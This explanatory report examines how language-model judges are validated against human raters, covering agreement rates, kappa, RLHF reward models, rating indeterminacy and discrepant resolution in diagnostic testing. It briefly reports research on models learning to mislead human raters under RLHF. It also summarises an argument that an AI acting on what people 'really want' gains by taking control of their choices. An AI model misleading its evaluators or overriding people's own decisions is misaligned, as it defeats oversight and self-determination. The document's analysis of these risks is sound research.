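# When a language-model judge disagrees with human raters because the raters are wrong

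## Judges, raters and the use of agreement as a test

A language-model judge is a language model that scores the output of an AI system or chooses the better of two outputs. Developers use judges because AI systems now produce a lot of free text, such as medical advice, summaries and explanations, that no simple program can check, and having people check it is slow and expensive. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge. In 2025, 46% used a judge, 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% reported comparing the judge with human ratings.

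When researchers compare a judge's scores or choices with those of human raters, the comparison is usually their main evidence that the judge works. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgments as the central criterion in the field. This criterion treats the raters' answers as the standard, so a judge is good to the extent that it reproduces them. But human raters make mistakes, and the test counts every disagreement against the judge, even when the judge is right.

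Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how much of a drug to take. Answer A gives one dose, without qualification, and it is too high. Answer B gives the correct range, adds that the right amount depends on kidney function, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Most raters recruited online prefer A, while the judge prefers B. In a standard validation study, this disagreement lowers the judge's score.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

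The usual design comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The prompt contains instructions to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, followed by the user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. The model writes a short comparison and ends with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which a program can read. In one variant, the judge grades a single answer from 1 to 10. In another, the prompt also contains a reference solution.

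Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what each score means. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found rubrics for criteria including factual accuracy, completeness, safety, empathy and clinical usefulness. Six of the studies also gave the judge retrieved material, such as clinical guidelines or patient records. In the drug question, a judge with a drug reference in its prompt can look up the dose, while a judge given only the question and the two answers has to rely on what it learned in training.

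Judges have weaknesses too. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, a 2023 model, two deliberately similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders. They also ran ten mathematics questions in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. When the prompt included GPT-4's own independent solution, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

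### How human raters work

Crowd raters are people recruited online without special expertise. On Chatbot Arena, the public website that Zheng and colleagues introduced, anyone can type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, without a list of criteria. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

For their other dataset, MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions and recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students. They counted these raters as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. The drug question calls for a stricter definition, since a graduate student in computer science has no particular advantage over the crowd in spotting an overdose. In this report, an expert label means a label from someone with training relevant to the item, such as a pharmacist for the drug question.

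Raters' accuracy depends on their working conditions as well as their training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The raters were native English speakers with experience of such tasks, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision as for an incorrect one. The researchers scored their decisions against gold labels, meaning labels treated as correct, which three to five other people had produced without a time limit. So a rating can differ from a gold label, even though both come from people, because the rater had less time.

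### Counting agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters, or a judge and a rater, give the same label. Suppose a researcher tests a judge on 100 medical questions like the one about the drug, each with a confident answer and a hedged one. The researcher then compares the judge's choices with the crowd's majority choice on each question.

| | Judge picks confident answer | Judge picks hedged answer | Total |
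|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd picks confident answer | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Crowd picks hedged answer | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Judge and crowd match on 70 + 10 = 80 items, an agreement rate of 80%. Both, however, choose the confident answer most of the time, so they would often match even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the two chose independently, each at its own overall rate, the expected agreement would be 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.679. Kappa compares the agreement beyond that level with the most that was possible beyond it:

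κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The value depends on how you define chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that one can also imagine each rater tossing a fair coin, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5. The same table then gives a kappa of 0.60. Even with one definition, the same raw agreement can give different kappas. Li and colleagues mention a dataset with 80% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.38 for the same raw agreement here, where one kind of answer dominates.

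Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for error. The drug question, one of the 12 items in the upper right cell, lowers kappa just as it lowers the raw agreement rate.

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six annotators decide whether model responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are among themselves. GPT-4 met a similar standard on MT-Bench, with agreement above 80%. In medicine, Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported agreement rates with experts, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. The choice of reference can change the rate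 considerably. In one of these studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Papers differ in how much authority they give to human ratings. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US central bank, had people and models sort articles as dovish, hawkish or not relevant. Pairs of human raters agreed only 67% to 68% of the time, so the paper treats the human majority as only the best available proxy for the true label. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives human ratings more authority, which is the more common approach. Its judges agreed with one another but correlated weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average of three annotators, and the paper concludes that the judges follow a shared model pattern and are no substitute for people. That conclusion may well be right, but the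 annotators themselves barely agreed on one criterion, comprehensiveness (0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure), so their average is a weak standard on that criterion at least.

Chance-corrected agreement measures are also a poor fit for validation studies that treat the human labels as the truth. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these measures were built for interchangeable raters who follow the same instructions on items with no known answer. Treating the human labels as the truth means the human raters and the model judge are not interchangeable.

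### From ratings to rewards

Unreliable ratings have larger consequences when developers use them to train a system than when they use them only to report benchmark results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

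In its usual form the reward model assigns every answer a number r, and training fits the numbers so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A, which confidently states too high a dose, the best fit for that pair gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's. The formula gives the same result whether the raters relied on knowledge or tone. If raters prefer confident answers across many questions, whether or not the answers are right, confidence itself raises the score, and training pushes the assistant towards it.

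A language-model judge can replace the reward model, with its verdicts used instead of the raters' comparisons. A judge can also be trained on human preferences, as a reward model is. Zheng and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a small open model on Chatbot Arena votes to act as a judge. Whether it is a reward model or a judge, the scorer is a value specifier, meaning that it defines in practice what a system is trained to treat as good. Even if developers write that they want accurate medical advice, the assistant learns to give whatever advice the scorer rewards.

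Wen and colleagues separate three easily confused quantities. The first is what we want, for instance that the stated dose is correct. They take this to be what experts, usually several of them, would establish without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is what raters approve, typically as individuals under time pressure. The third is what the trained scorer rewards, which is an inexpensive imitation of the raters' approval and inherits their weaknesses. In the drug example, we want B but raters prefer A. A reward model fitted to the crowd's ratings would score A higher, whereas the judge picks B. An agreement test measures how closely the scorer matches the raters, but for a value specifier, the match that matters is between the scorer and what we want.

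In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, agreement with raters diverged from correctness. Ten students judged whether programs were correct, with ten minutes for each program. Because the students mostly used a few simple tests, the researchers built a scorer that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Its verdicts correlated with the students' ratings at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between students. Actual correctness, meaning a pass on the full set of tests (34 per problem on average), correlated with the ratings at only 0.49. Anyone choosing a scorer by its agreement with these raters would therefore have picked the two easy tests over the full set.

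### What a disagreement can mean

The drug example includes the correct answer, but a researcher running a validation study usually sees only that the crowd chose A and the judge chose B. Several explanations fit that disagreement.

The raters may be wrong, in the sense that their ratings depart from the standard they were meant to apply. If they were told to prefer the more accurate answer, a vote for the answer with the overdose is an error. Some rater errors are random, like a slip of the mouse, and average out over many votes. But a preference for confident answers is systematic, so a hundred more crowd raters would mostly confirm the majority for A.

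The judge may be wrong. The labels would be the same if the dose in A were correct and B's cautious range were out of date. A judge that scores hedged answers higher whatever their content would produce this pattern, as would one that lacks accurate information about the drug.

Both choices may also be reasonable. Suppose both doses lie within the accepted range, and the instruction is to choose the more helpful answer. One reader values a direct reply, another values the warning about kidney function, and the instruction does not say which should count for more. Real cases are often harder to classify. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used judges to check whether sources supported the claims in AI search results. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The paper attributes this to the model applying a stricter criterion than the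 annotator to borderline claims, but the same 12 disagreements would have appeared if the annotator had been too lenient.

Finally, judge and raters may have performed different tasks. Chatbot Arena voters follow their own preference, while the judge in the same study had six named criteria and an instruction to disregard length. This can happen even when both follow the same procedure. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human annotator labelled 521 fields of AI-generated references using the same two questions, and agreed on 80.4% of them (kappa 0.67). Much of the disagreement came from two kinds of field. One was the identifier that locates a paper online, where the annotator accepted a preprint and its published version as variants of the same work and the judge did not. The two had interpreted the rule differently rather than misread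 a reference. Without these two kinds of field, kappa rose to 0.84. *Tiny Moves* (2026) gave its human raters the exact prompt that the judge received, to guard against this problem.

All of these explanations start from a visible disagreement. If the judge had also preferred the overdose, the item would have counted as an agreement, and a researcher who re-examined only the disagreements would have missed it. There is some reason to expect such shared errors, because judges and people have some of the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that human raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Li and colleagues report that judges reward fluent text even when it is inaccurate and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. Zheng and colleagues originally argued for using models as judges on the grounds that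 many had already been trained with RLHF and so matched human preferences well. That training could also pass on the preference for confident wrong answers. Any number of the 80 agreements in the table of 100 questions could be shared errors without changing the agreement rate or kappa.

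## What makes a rating an error and not a different view

A researcher who says that raters got an item wrong is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The rater's task was to apply some standard.
2. The rating departs from that standard.
3. No reasonable reading of the instructions explains the departure.

If all three hold, the rating is a rater error. Calling it an error doesn't mean the rater is to blame. Wen and colleagues' raters worked under a tight time limit, and some of their wrong decisions were probably the best anyone could have made in that time.

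Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever reply they prefer, so a vote there can hardly break the instructions. Calling such a vote an error requires some other standard, such as what the voter would have chosen with better information.

Some research treats human preference as the standard. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that every answer has a hidden human preference score, Z, and model the judge's score as βZ + γX, where X stands for features of the answer such as length, creativity or factuality. The term γX represents the judge's deviation from people, so if a judge gives factuality more weight than the raters do, the correction removes the difference. Maia Polo and colleagues grant that some gaps reflect human bias, but they argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the goal is alignment with people. This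 is a sensible way to predict ratings, but it cannot show that the raters were wrong, because the model defines their shared preference as correct.

The claim that a rating departs from the standard needs evidence beyond the judge's own verdict. Disagreement among raters can sometimes be part of that evidence. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that disagreement can indicate an error where only one label can be correct. If two raters give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which.

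The last premise is false more often than one might expect. In the citation study, for example, the judge and the annotator disagreed about preprints because the rule had two reasonable readings, so neither had made an error.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose B is the better answer by the agreed standard, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it because some raters guess or click the wrong button. If the raters choose independently, the majority of 101 raters will pick B about 98% of the time. But if A's confident tone attracts raters and lowers each one's chance of choosing B to 40%, the majority will pick B about 2% of the time.

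The errors are random in the first situation and systematic in the second. High agreement among raters therefore rules out much of the random error but little of the systematic error.

### Four candidate standards

Where they apply, facts are the firmest standard for judging a rating wrong. A drug has a safe dose range whatever the raters think. But facts do not determine whether a short correct answer is better than a long correct one, and researchers often lack the relevant facts, which may be why they asked for ratings.

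Judging ratings against the **written rubric** covers more cases and gives raters fair notice of what counts. The main objection is that a rubric can be wrong. If it rewards detail, it may favour a long, incorrect answer, and a rater who rewards the correct one instead breaks the rubric but serves its purpose. Rubrics also contain words like "helpful" that need interpretation.

Comparing a rating with **the rater's own informed judgment** avoids imposing an outside view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this standard. It treats as error any difference between the options a rater marks and those the rater would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully.

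In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither. The annotators could choose more than one label, and they wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

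The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. But if each label counts once per pair, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. The researchers took the pairs from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary data would probably contain fewer errors and less variation.

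Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label was therefore an error by that annotator's own judgment but valid by majority opinion.

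Philosophers have debated a more ambitious version of this standard. In *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton (1986) proposed roughly that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for them in their actual situation. This explains how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the authority on it.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objected that no single person could take in everything that full information requires. Knowing what one life is like from the inside may depend on not knowing another. A life of untroubled faith, for example, may feel the way it does partly because the believer has never lived with doubt. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned why the informed version of a person should have authority. Someone who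 had absorbed all that information might have such a different character that they could no longer speak for the original person. A simpler difficulty is that information can change a desire without showing that it was a mistake. For example, a vivid description of digestion can put someone off dinner.

These objections are weaker when a researcher tells a rater one relevant fact, such as the correct dose, and asks again. But the researcher still chooses which fact to mention and how. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that arguing with people can change what they consider rational. A rater who changes a vote may therefore have corrected a mistake or just given in.

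Expert opinion is useful when the facts are hard to check, but it has limits. A pharmacist knows which dose is safe but has no special knowledge of how much reassurance a patient ought to want. Experts can also share a mistake they learned in training. An expert label is itself a rating, so calling it wrong depends on the same three premises.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A says 1991 and answer B says 1989. A rater told to choose the more accurate answer picks A. Any reference work will show that this is an error. But if the rater was told to choose the more helpful answer, and A explained the events much better apart from the date, the choice could be a deliberate trade-off. To find out, the researcher could point out the wrong date and ask again. If the rater had missed it and now prefers B, that is good evidence of an error. If the rater already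 knew and still prefers A, the disagreement is about how much one wrong date should count.

A user shares a poem and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A calls it moving and ready. Answer B says that the rhymes are forced and the last stanza repeats the first. Raters choose A. They seem to have rewarded sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The quality of a poem is partly a matter of taste, but the user asked whether this one was ready for a magazine, and magazine editors can say whether they would print it. A series of rejections would be weaker evidence, since magazines also reject good poems. If most editors would turn the poem down for the reasons in B, the vote for A is an error by the standard that the user set. If the user had only wanted to share a poem written for a friend's wedding, the editors'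 opinion would not have mattered, and warm praise might have been the better reply.

*A blunt or a gentle reply to grief.* A user's father has died of a heart attack after a day of chest pain, and the user asks whether calling an ambulance sooner would have saved him. The blunt reply says that earlier treatment would probably have improved his chances. The gentle reply says that the signs are easy to miss and asks how the user is coping. Both are medically accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which is better, and experts also disagree about empathy. The best evidence is what this user wanted, which a crowd rater can only guess. If the user later says that the gentle reply felt evasive, a rater who picked it when asked to choose for that user guessed wrong, though the same vote could be right for someone else. Without evidence from the user, nobody can show that either choice is an error,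 unless the gentle reply falsely claims that an ambulance could have made no difference.

Two raters judge a reply that explains which household cleaners produce toxic gas when mixed. One marks it harmful because someone could misuse the information. The other marks it harmless because it will mostly prevent accidents. If the raters are asked only "Is this reply harmful?", both answers are reasonable and neither is an error. If their instructions define harmful as "likely to cause more injuries than it prevents", they disagree about a fact, and injury data could in principle show who is wrong.

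### When more than one answer is reasonable

The cleaner question is an example of what Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy, in which the instructions don't give enough information to identify a single correct rating. Standard studies hide this by using forced choice, which makes raters pick one option even if they consider two reasonable. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set.

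Suppose 100 raters assess the reply about cleaners. Under forced choice, 30 say "harmful" and 70 say "not harmful". These numbers fit a population in which all 70 consider "harmful" unreasonable. They also fit one in which 21 of the 70 consider both answers reasonable and happened to choose "not harmful". If raters could mark both answers, 30 would mark "harmful" in the first population and 51 in the second. A filter that blocks a reply when at least half the raters consider "harmful" a reasonable answer would therefore allow this reply in the first population and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes are not enough to distinguish such populations, even when no rater makes an error, unless the options themselves remove the ambiguity, as a clearly defined "maybe" would.

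Forced choice can also create disagreements in which nobody is wrong, because a judge and a rater who both consider the two answers reasonable may still pick different ones.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this affects the choice of judge. They ran eight commercial models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in both formats on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment was toxic or a summary was fluent. The existing human data contained only forced choices, which don't show every option a rater found reasonable. The researchers therefore assumed a range of values for the share of raters who picked the negative option but would also have accepted the positive one, and calculated the results for each.

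They then compared judges on two jobs, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. The judge with the best forced-choice agreement was often not the best at these jobs. For fluent summaries, one common measure of the distance between the judge's and the raters' choices ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the bias by 28 percentage points. In an experiment on toxic comments with five judges, the judge chosen by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. The size of these differences depends on the assumptions about human raters.

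A comparison based on response sets largely avoided the problem, and it worked almost as well when only a small sample of items had human ratings in both formats. Raters giving response sets can still make errors, by overlooking a reasonable option or accepting an unreasonable one. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that human errors unrelated to the differences between judges barely affected this comparison. Their analysis shows that the ranking can reverse, however, when errors push the ratings towards the worse judge. For example, if raters lean towards confident answers, a judge with the same leaning has an unfair advantage.

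### Why votes alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

It might seem possible to avoid choosing a standard by collecting enough votes and working out what the raters value. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person with two components. A reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, π, and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes:

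p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two.

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In every pair one answer is confident and the other is hedged. The confident answer is correct in 60 pairs and the hedged one in 40. The rater always picks the confident answer.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Votes for the confident answer | Mistakes |
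|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Takes confidence as a sign of accuracy | 100 | 40 |
| The confident answer | Picks what they want | 100 | 0 |
| The incorrect answer | Takes confidence as a sign of inaccuracy | 100 | 60 |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the confident answer by habit | 100 | 0 |

All four accounts predict every vote, yet they disagree about the number of mistakes. More votes of the same kind would not help.

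Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The account on which people want exactly what they choose is very short by this measure, because it needs only a description of their behaviour and a few extra lines. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity therefore favours accounts like the one in which the rater never makes a mistake. Simplicity also gives no way to distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way.

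The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that meet a reasonableness condition. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments.

Solving this problem requires what they call normative assumptions, about which desires are likely or what counts as roughly rational, because observation alone cannot supply them. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip at random. For two options, this assumption leads to the formula that reward models use to turn ratings into scores. A standard reward model therefore treats occasional departures from raters' usual preferences as random error, and a steady preference for confident answers as something raters value.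 Other researchers have built in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, so that a model can recognise some systematic mistakes.

One reply is to observe people in more revealing situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. We could watch what she does when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that our interpretation of her behaviour already relies on many normative assumptions. For the drug question, we could similarly show raters the correct dose and ask them to vote again, but we would be assuming that the informed vote better reflects what they want.

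Most people would accept that assumption, so another possible reply is that the assumptions are necessary but may be easy to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. People often make the same judgments about who is being irrational, which they take to mean that people share normative assumptions. But they also cite evidence that these judgments vary between and within cultures.

Rating tasks also have the advantage that the researcher can set the goal instead of inferring it. If the instructions say to pick the correct answer, the rater in the table made 40 errors, whatever they privately wanted. This works for accuracy tasks, but not when a developer collects open-ended votes to find out what people value. Training a reward model on votes is closer to the second case.

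### When "error" becomes a reason to overrule people

Anyone who dislikes a set of ratings can call them biased. A judge's developer has an obvious motive to do so, since each disagreement attributed to rater error counts in the judge's favour instead of against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme form of this problem. If an AI system acts on its estimate of what a person really wants, and the person's own choices fall short of that goal, the system does better by its own measure when it takes control of those choices. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this loss of control the darker side of that argument. They acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination. A person may reasonably want to make their own decisions even if someone else would make them better.

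Treating every rating as correct does not protect people. A user who asks about a drug wants a safe dose, and they should not be given an overdose because most raters preferred that answer. The raters have no claim to decide this for the user, who will take the drug, so correcting their label doesn't override anyone's choice about their own life.

If the grieving user says they wanted the blunt reply, a developer who calls that preference a mistake is claiming to know better than the user how the user should be treated. That claim needs much stronger evidence than correcting a dose does, and preferably the user's own agreement after reflection.

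A developer can choose one definition of "harmful", but should present it as a choice. If the developer calls the other definition an error and trains a system on the "corrected" labels, the system will apply one contested view to everyone who uses it.

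## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Some items, such as a question about the safe dose of a drug, have one correct label that everyone involved would accept. For these items, it makes sense to ask how accurate the judge and the raters are, and how much their agreement rate reveals about the accuracy of either.

### From accuracy to agreement

Let j be the probability that the judge labels an item correctly, and h the same probability for a human rater. Each item has two possible labels, one of them correct. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so that a rater's mistake on an item makes a mistake by the judge neither more nor less likely. Judge and rater then agree when both are right, which has probability jh, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − j)(1 − h). With only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer. So

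agreement = jh + (1 − j)(1 − h)

If the judge is right 90% of the time and the rater 80%, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items and disagree on the other 26%. The judge alone is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all items and the rater alone on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the judge is right in 18/26, or 69%, of the disagreements. A validation study that treats the ratings as the truth would put the judge's error rate at 26% instead of the true 10%.

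If raters are right on 80% of items, a perfect judge would agree with them only 80% of the time, because it would disagree on every item they got wrong. A judge whose errors are independent of theirs can't agree with them more often than that. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of items must be repeating at least half of their mistakes, because they are wrong on 20% of items and it disagrees with them on only 10%.

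Without the assumption of independence, an agreement rate says little about accuracy. On every disagreement about a two-way label exactly one side is right, which gives a simple identity:

j = h + (share of items only the judge gets right) − (share only the rater gets right)

If raters are 80% accurate and a judge agrees with them on 74% of items, the judge's accuracy could be as low as 54% or as high as 94%. It is 80 − 26 = 54% if the raters are right in every disagreement. It is 80 + 20 − 6 = 94% if the judge corrects all of the raters' mistakes, which make up 20% of items, and is wrong on the other 6% of items where they disagree.

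Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In the 2003 draft of its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews such tests, points out that two tests can agree on an incorrect diagnosis. The agency adds that agreement depends on the mix of patients. If two tests agree closely on healthy people and poorly on sick people, agreement falls as the share of sick people rises, although neither test has changed. The mix of easy and hard items affects a judge's agreement rate in the same way. A judge that agrees with raters on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones has an overall rate of 88% when four-fifths of the items are easy, and 67% when four-fifths are hard.

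### Choosing a judge by agreement

Developers often compare several judges and keep the one that agrees most with the raters. With independent errors this works, provided the raters are right more often than not. Rearranging the formula gives

agreement = (1 − h) + j(2h − 1)

When h is above one half, agreement rises with j, so the most accurate judge also has the highest agreement rate. Under the same assumption, the common practice of comparing judge-human agreement with agreement between humans is sound. If all raters are equally accurate, a judge agrees with them at least as often as they agree with one another if and only if j is at least h. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the agreement rate was 88.9% between annotators and 86.7% between the judge and annotators. If every item had one correct label and all errors were independent, these rates would correspond to accuracies of about 94% for the annotators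 and 92% for the judge.

The method fails when some judges share more of the raters' errors than others do. Here are four judges, all tested against raters who are 80% accurate:

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 80% |
| Makes few errors, independent of the raters' | 90% | 74% |
| Makes more errors, independent of the raters' | 70% | 62% |
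| Copies the raters | 80% | 100% |

A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement rate would choose one that copies the raters, mistakes included, over one that makes no mistakes. Few judges copy raters perfectly, but any judge that has learned some of their habits agrees with them more often on items where those habits cause errors. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt and keeping the version that agrees best also selects for those habits, even if nobody intends it.

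On items that mislead most raters, a more accurate judge agrees with raters less often than a less accurate one, even when errors are independent. If a confident tone lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater on 42% of these items, while a judge that is right 60% of the time agrees on 48%. Using the majority vote widens this gap, because the majority of 101 such raters is nearly always wrong. The better judge agrees with the majority on about 12% of items and the worse judge on about 40%.

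### Resolving only the disagreements

An obvious remedy is to ask an expert who is right when the judge and rater disagree, and several studies of judges have done so. This takes little of the expert's time, because the judge and rater agree on most items and the expert reviews only the rest. Medical researchers call the method discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis, and debated it for years.

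New tests for chlamydia detected the bacterium's genetic material. The established test, cell culture, missed many infections, so when a new test found one of these, a comparison with culture counted it as a false positive. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) examined the usual solution. Researchers ran a further test on specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, and reclassified the confirmed ones as infected. They then recalculated the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

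Green and colleagues found that discrepant analysis biased estimates of specificity only slightly, and generally less than using culture as the standard did. Its estimates of sensitivity were less reliable because they depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

An invented example shows how both results can arise. Of 10,000 patients, 500 are infected. Culture detects 70% of infections and the new test detects 90%, with independent errors. Culture gives no false positives, and the new test gives them for 1% of uninfected people. Judged against culture, the new test's specificity appears to be only 97.6%, because culture missed 135 infections that the new test found. Retesting the disagreements with a perfect confirmatory test corrects these cases and raises the estimate to 99.0%, the true value. Estimated sensitivity is then 93%, slightly above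 the true 90%, because the 15 infected people whom both tests missed are never retested.

Suppose culture also gives false positives for 1% of uninfected people. Of these 95 people, 94 correctly test negative on the new test. This procedure does not retest people with that combination of results, so it counts the 94 as infections that the new test missed, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 78%.

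Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the conclusion that the bias in specificity was small. Using a published example, he argued that the method could substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. In discrepant analysis, the new test's result determines which patients are checked again. Hadgu objected to this in principle, because a new test should have no part in deciding who is infected when it is being measured against that decision. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually favours the new test, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the share of abnormal specimens.

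In its draft guidance, the FDA sided with the critics and listed discrepant resolution among inappropriate practices. The draft states that resolving only the disagreements gives no valid estimate of sensitivity or specificity, even with a perfect resolving test. The agency received 11 comments before issuing the final FDA guidance (2007), which still gave special attention to the method's problems, according to The Gray Sheet's trade-press report *FDA diagnostics guidance*.

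Researchers still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, published in 2022, used DNA sequencing to resolve 32 disagreements about chlamydia in cervical swabs. Sequencing supported the new test in 19 of them, and the study reported a sensitivity of 99.4% after resolution. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, resolution raised a new test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. Some of that increase may come from correcting the older test's errors, but we can't tell how much from the resolved cases alone.

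The same problem can make a judge look almost perfect. Here judge and rater have labelled 100 items, and some of their errors are shared:

| | Rater right | Rater wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Judge wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the rater agree on 86 items, 78 that both get right and 8 that both get wrong. An expert reviews the other 14 and sides with the judge on 12 and the rater on 2. If the researcher accepts all 86 agreements as correct, the judge appears to be right on 86 + 12 = 98 items and the rater on 86 + 2 = 88. The true scores are 90 for the judge and 80 for the rater, so counting the 8 shared errors as correct raises both scores by 8.

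Both scores rise by 8 points because the judge and the rater were both wrong on 8 items that nobody reviewed. If their errors were independent and their accuracies unchanged, they would both be wrong on only 2 items, and the method would inflate each score by 2 points. So whether discrepant resolution does much harm depends mainly on how many errors the two share, which resolving disagreements cannot reveal.

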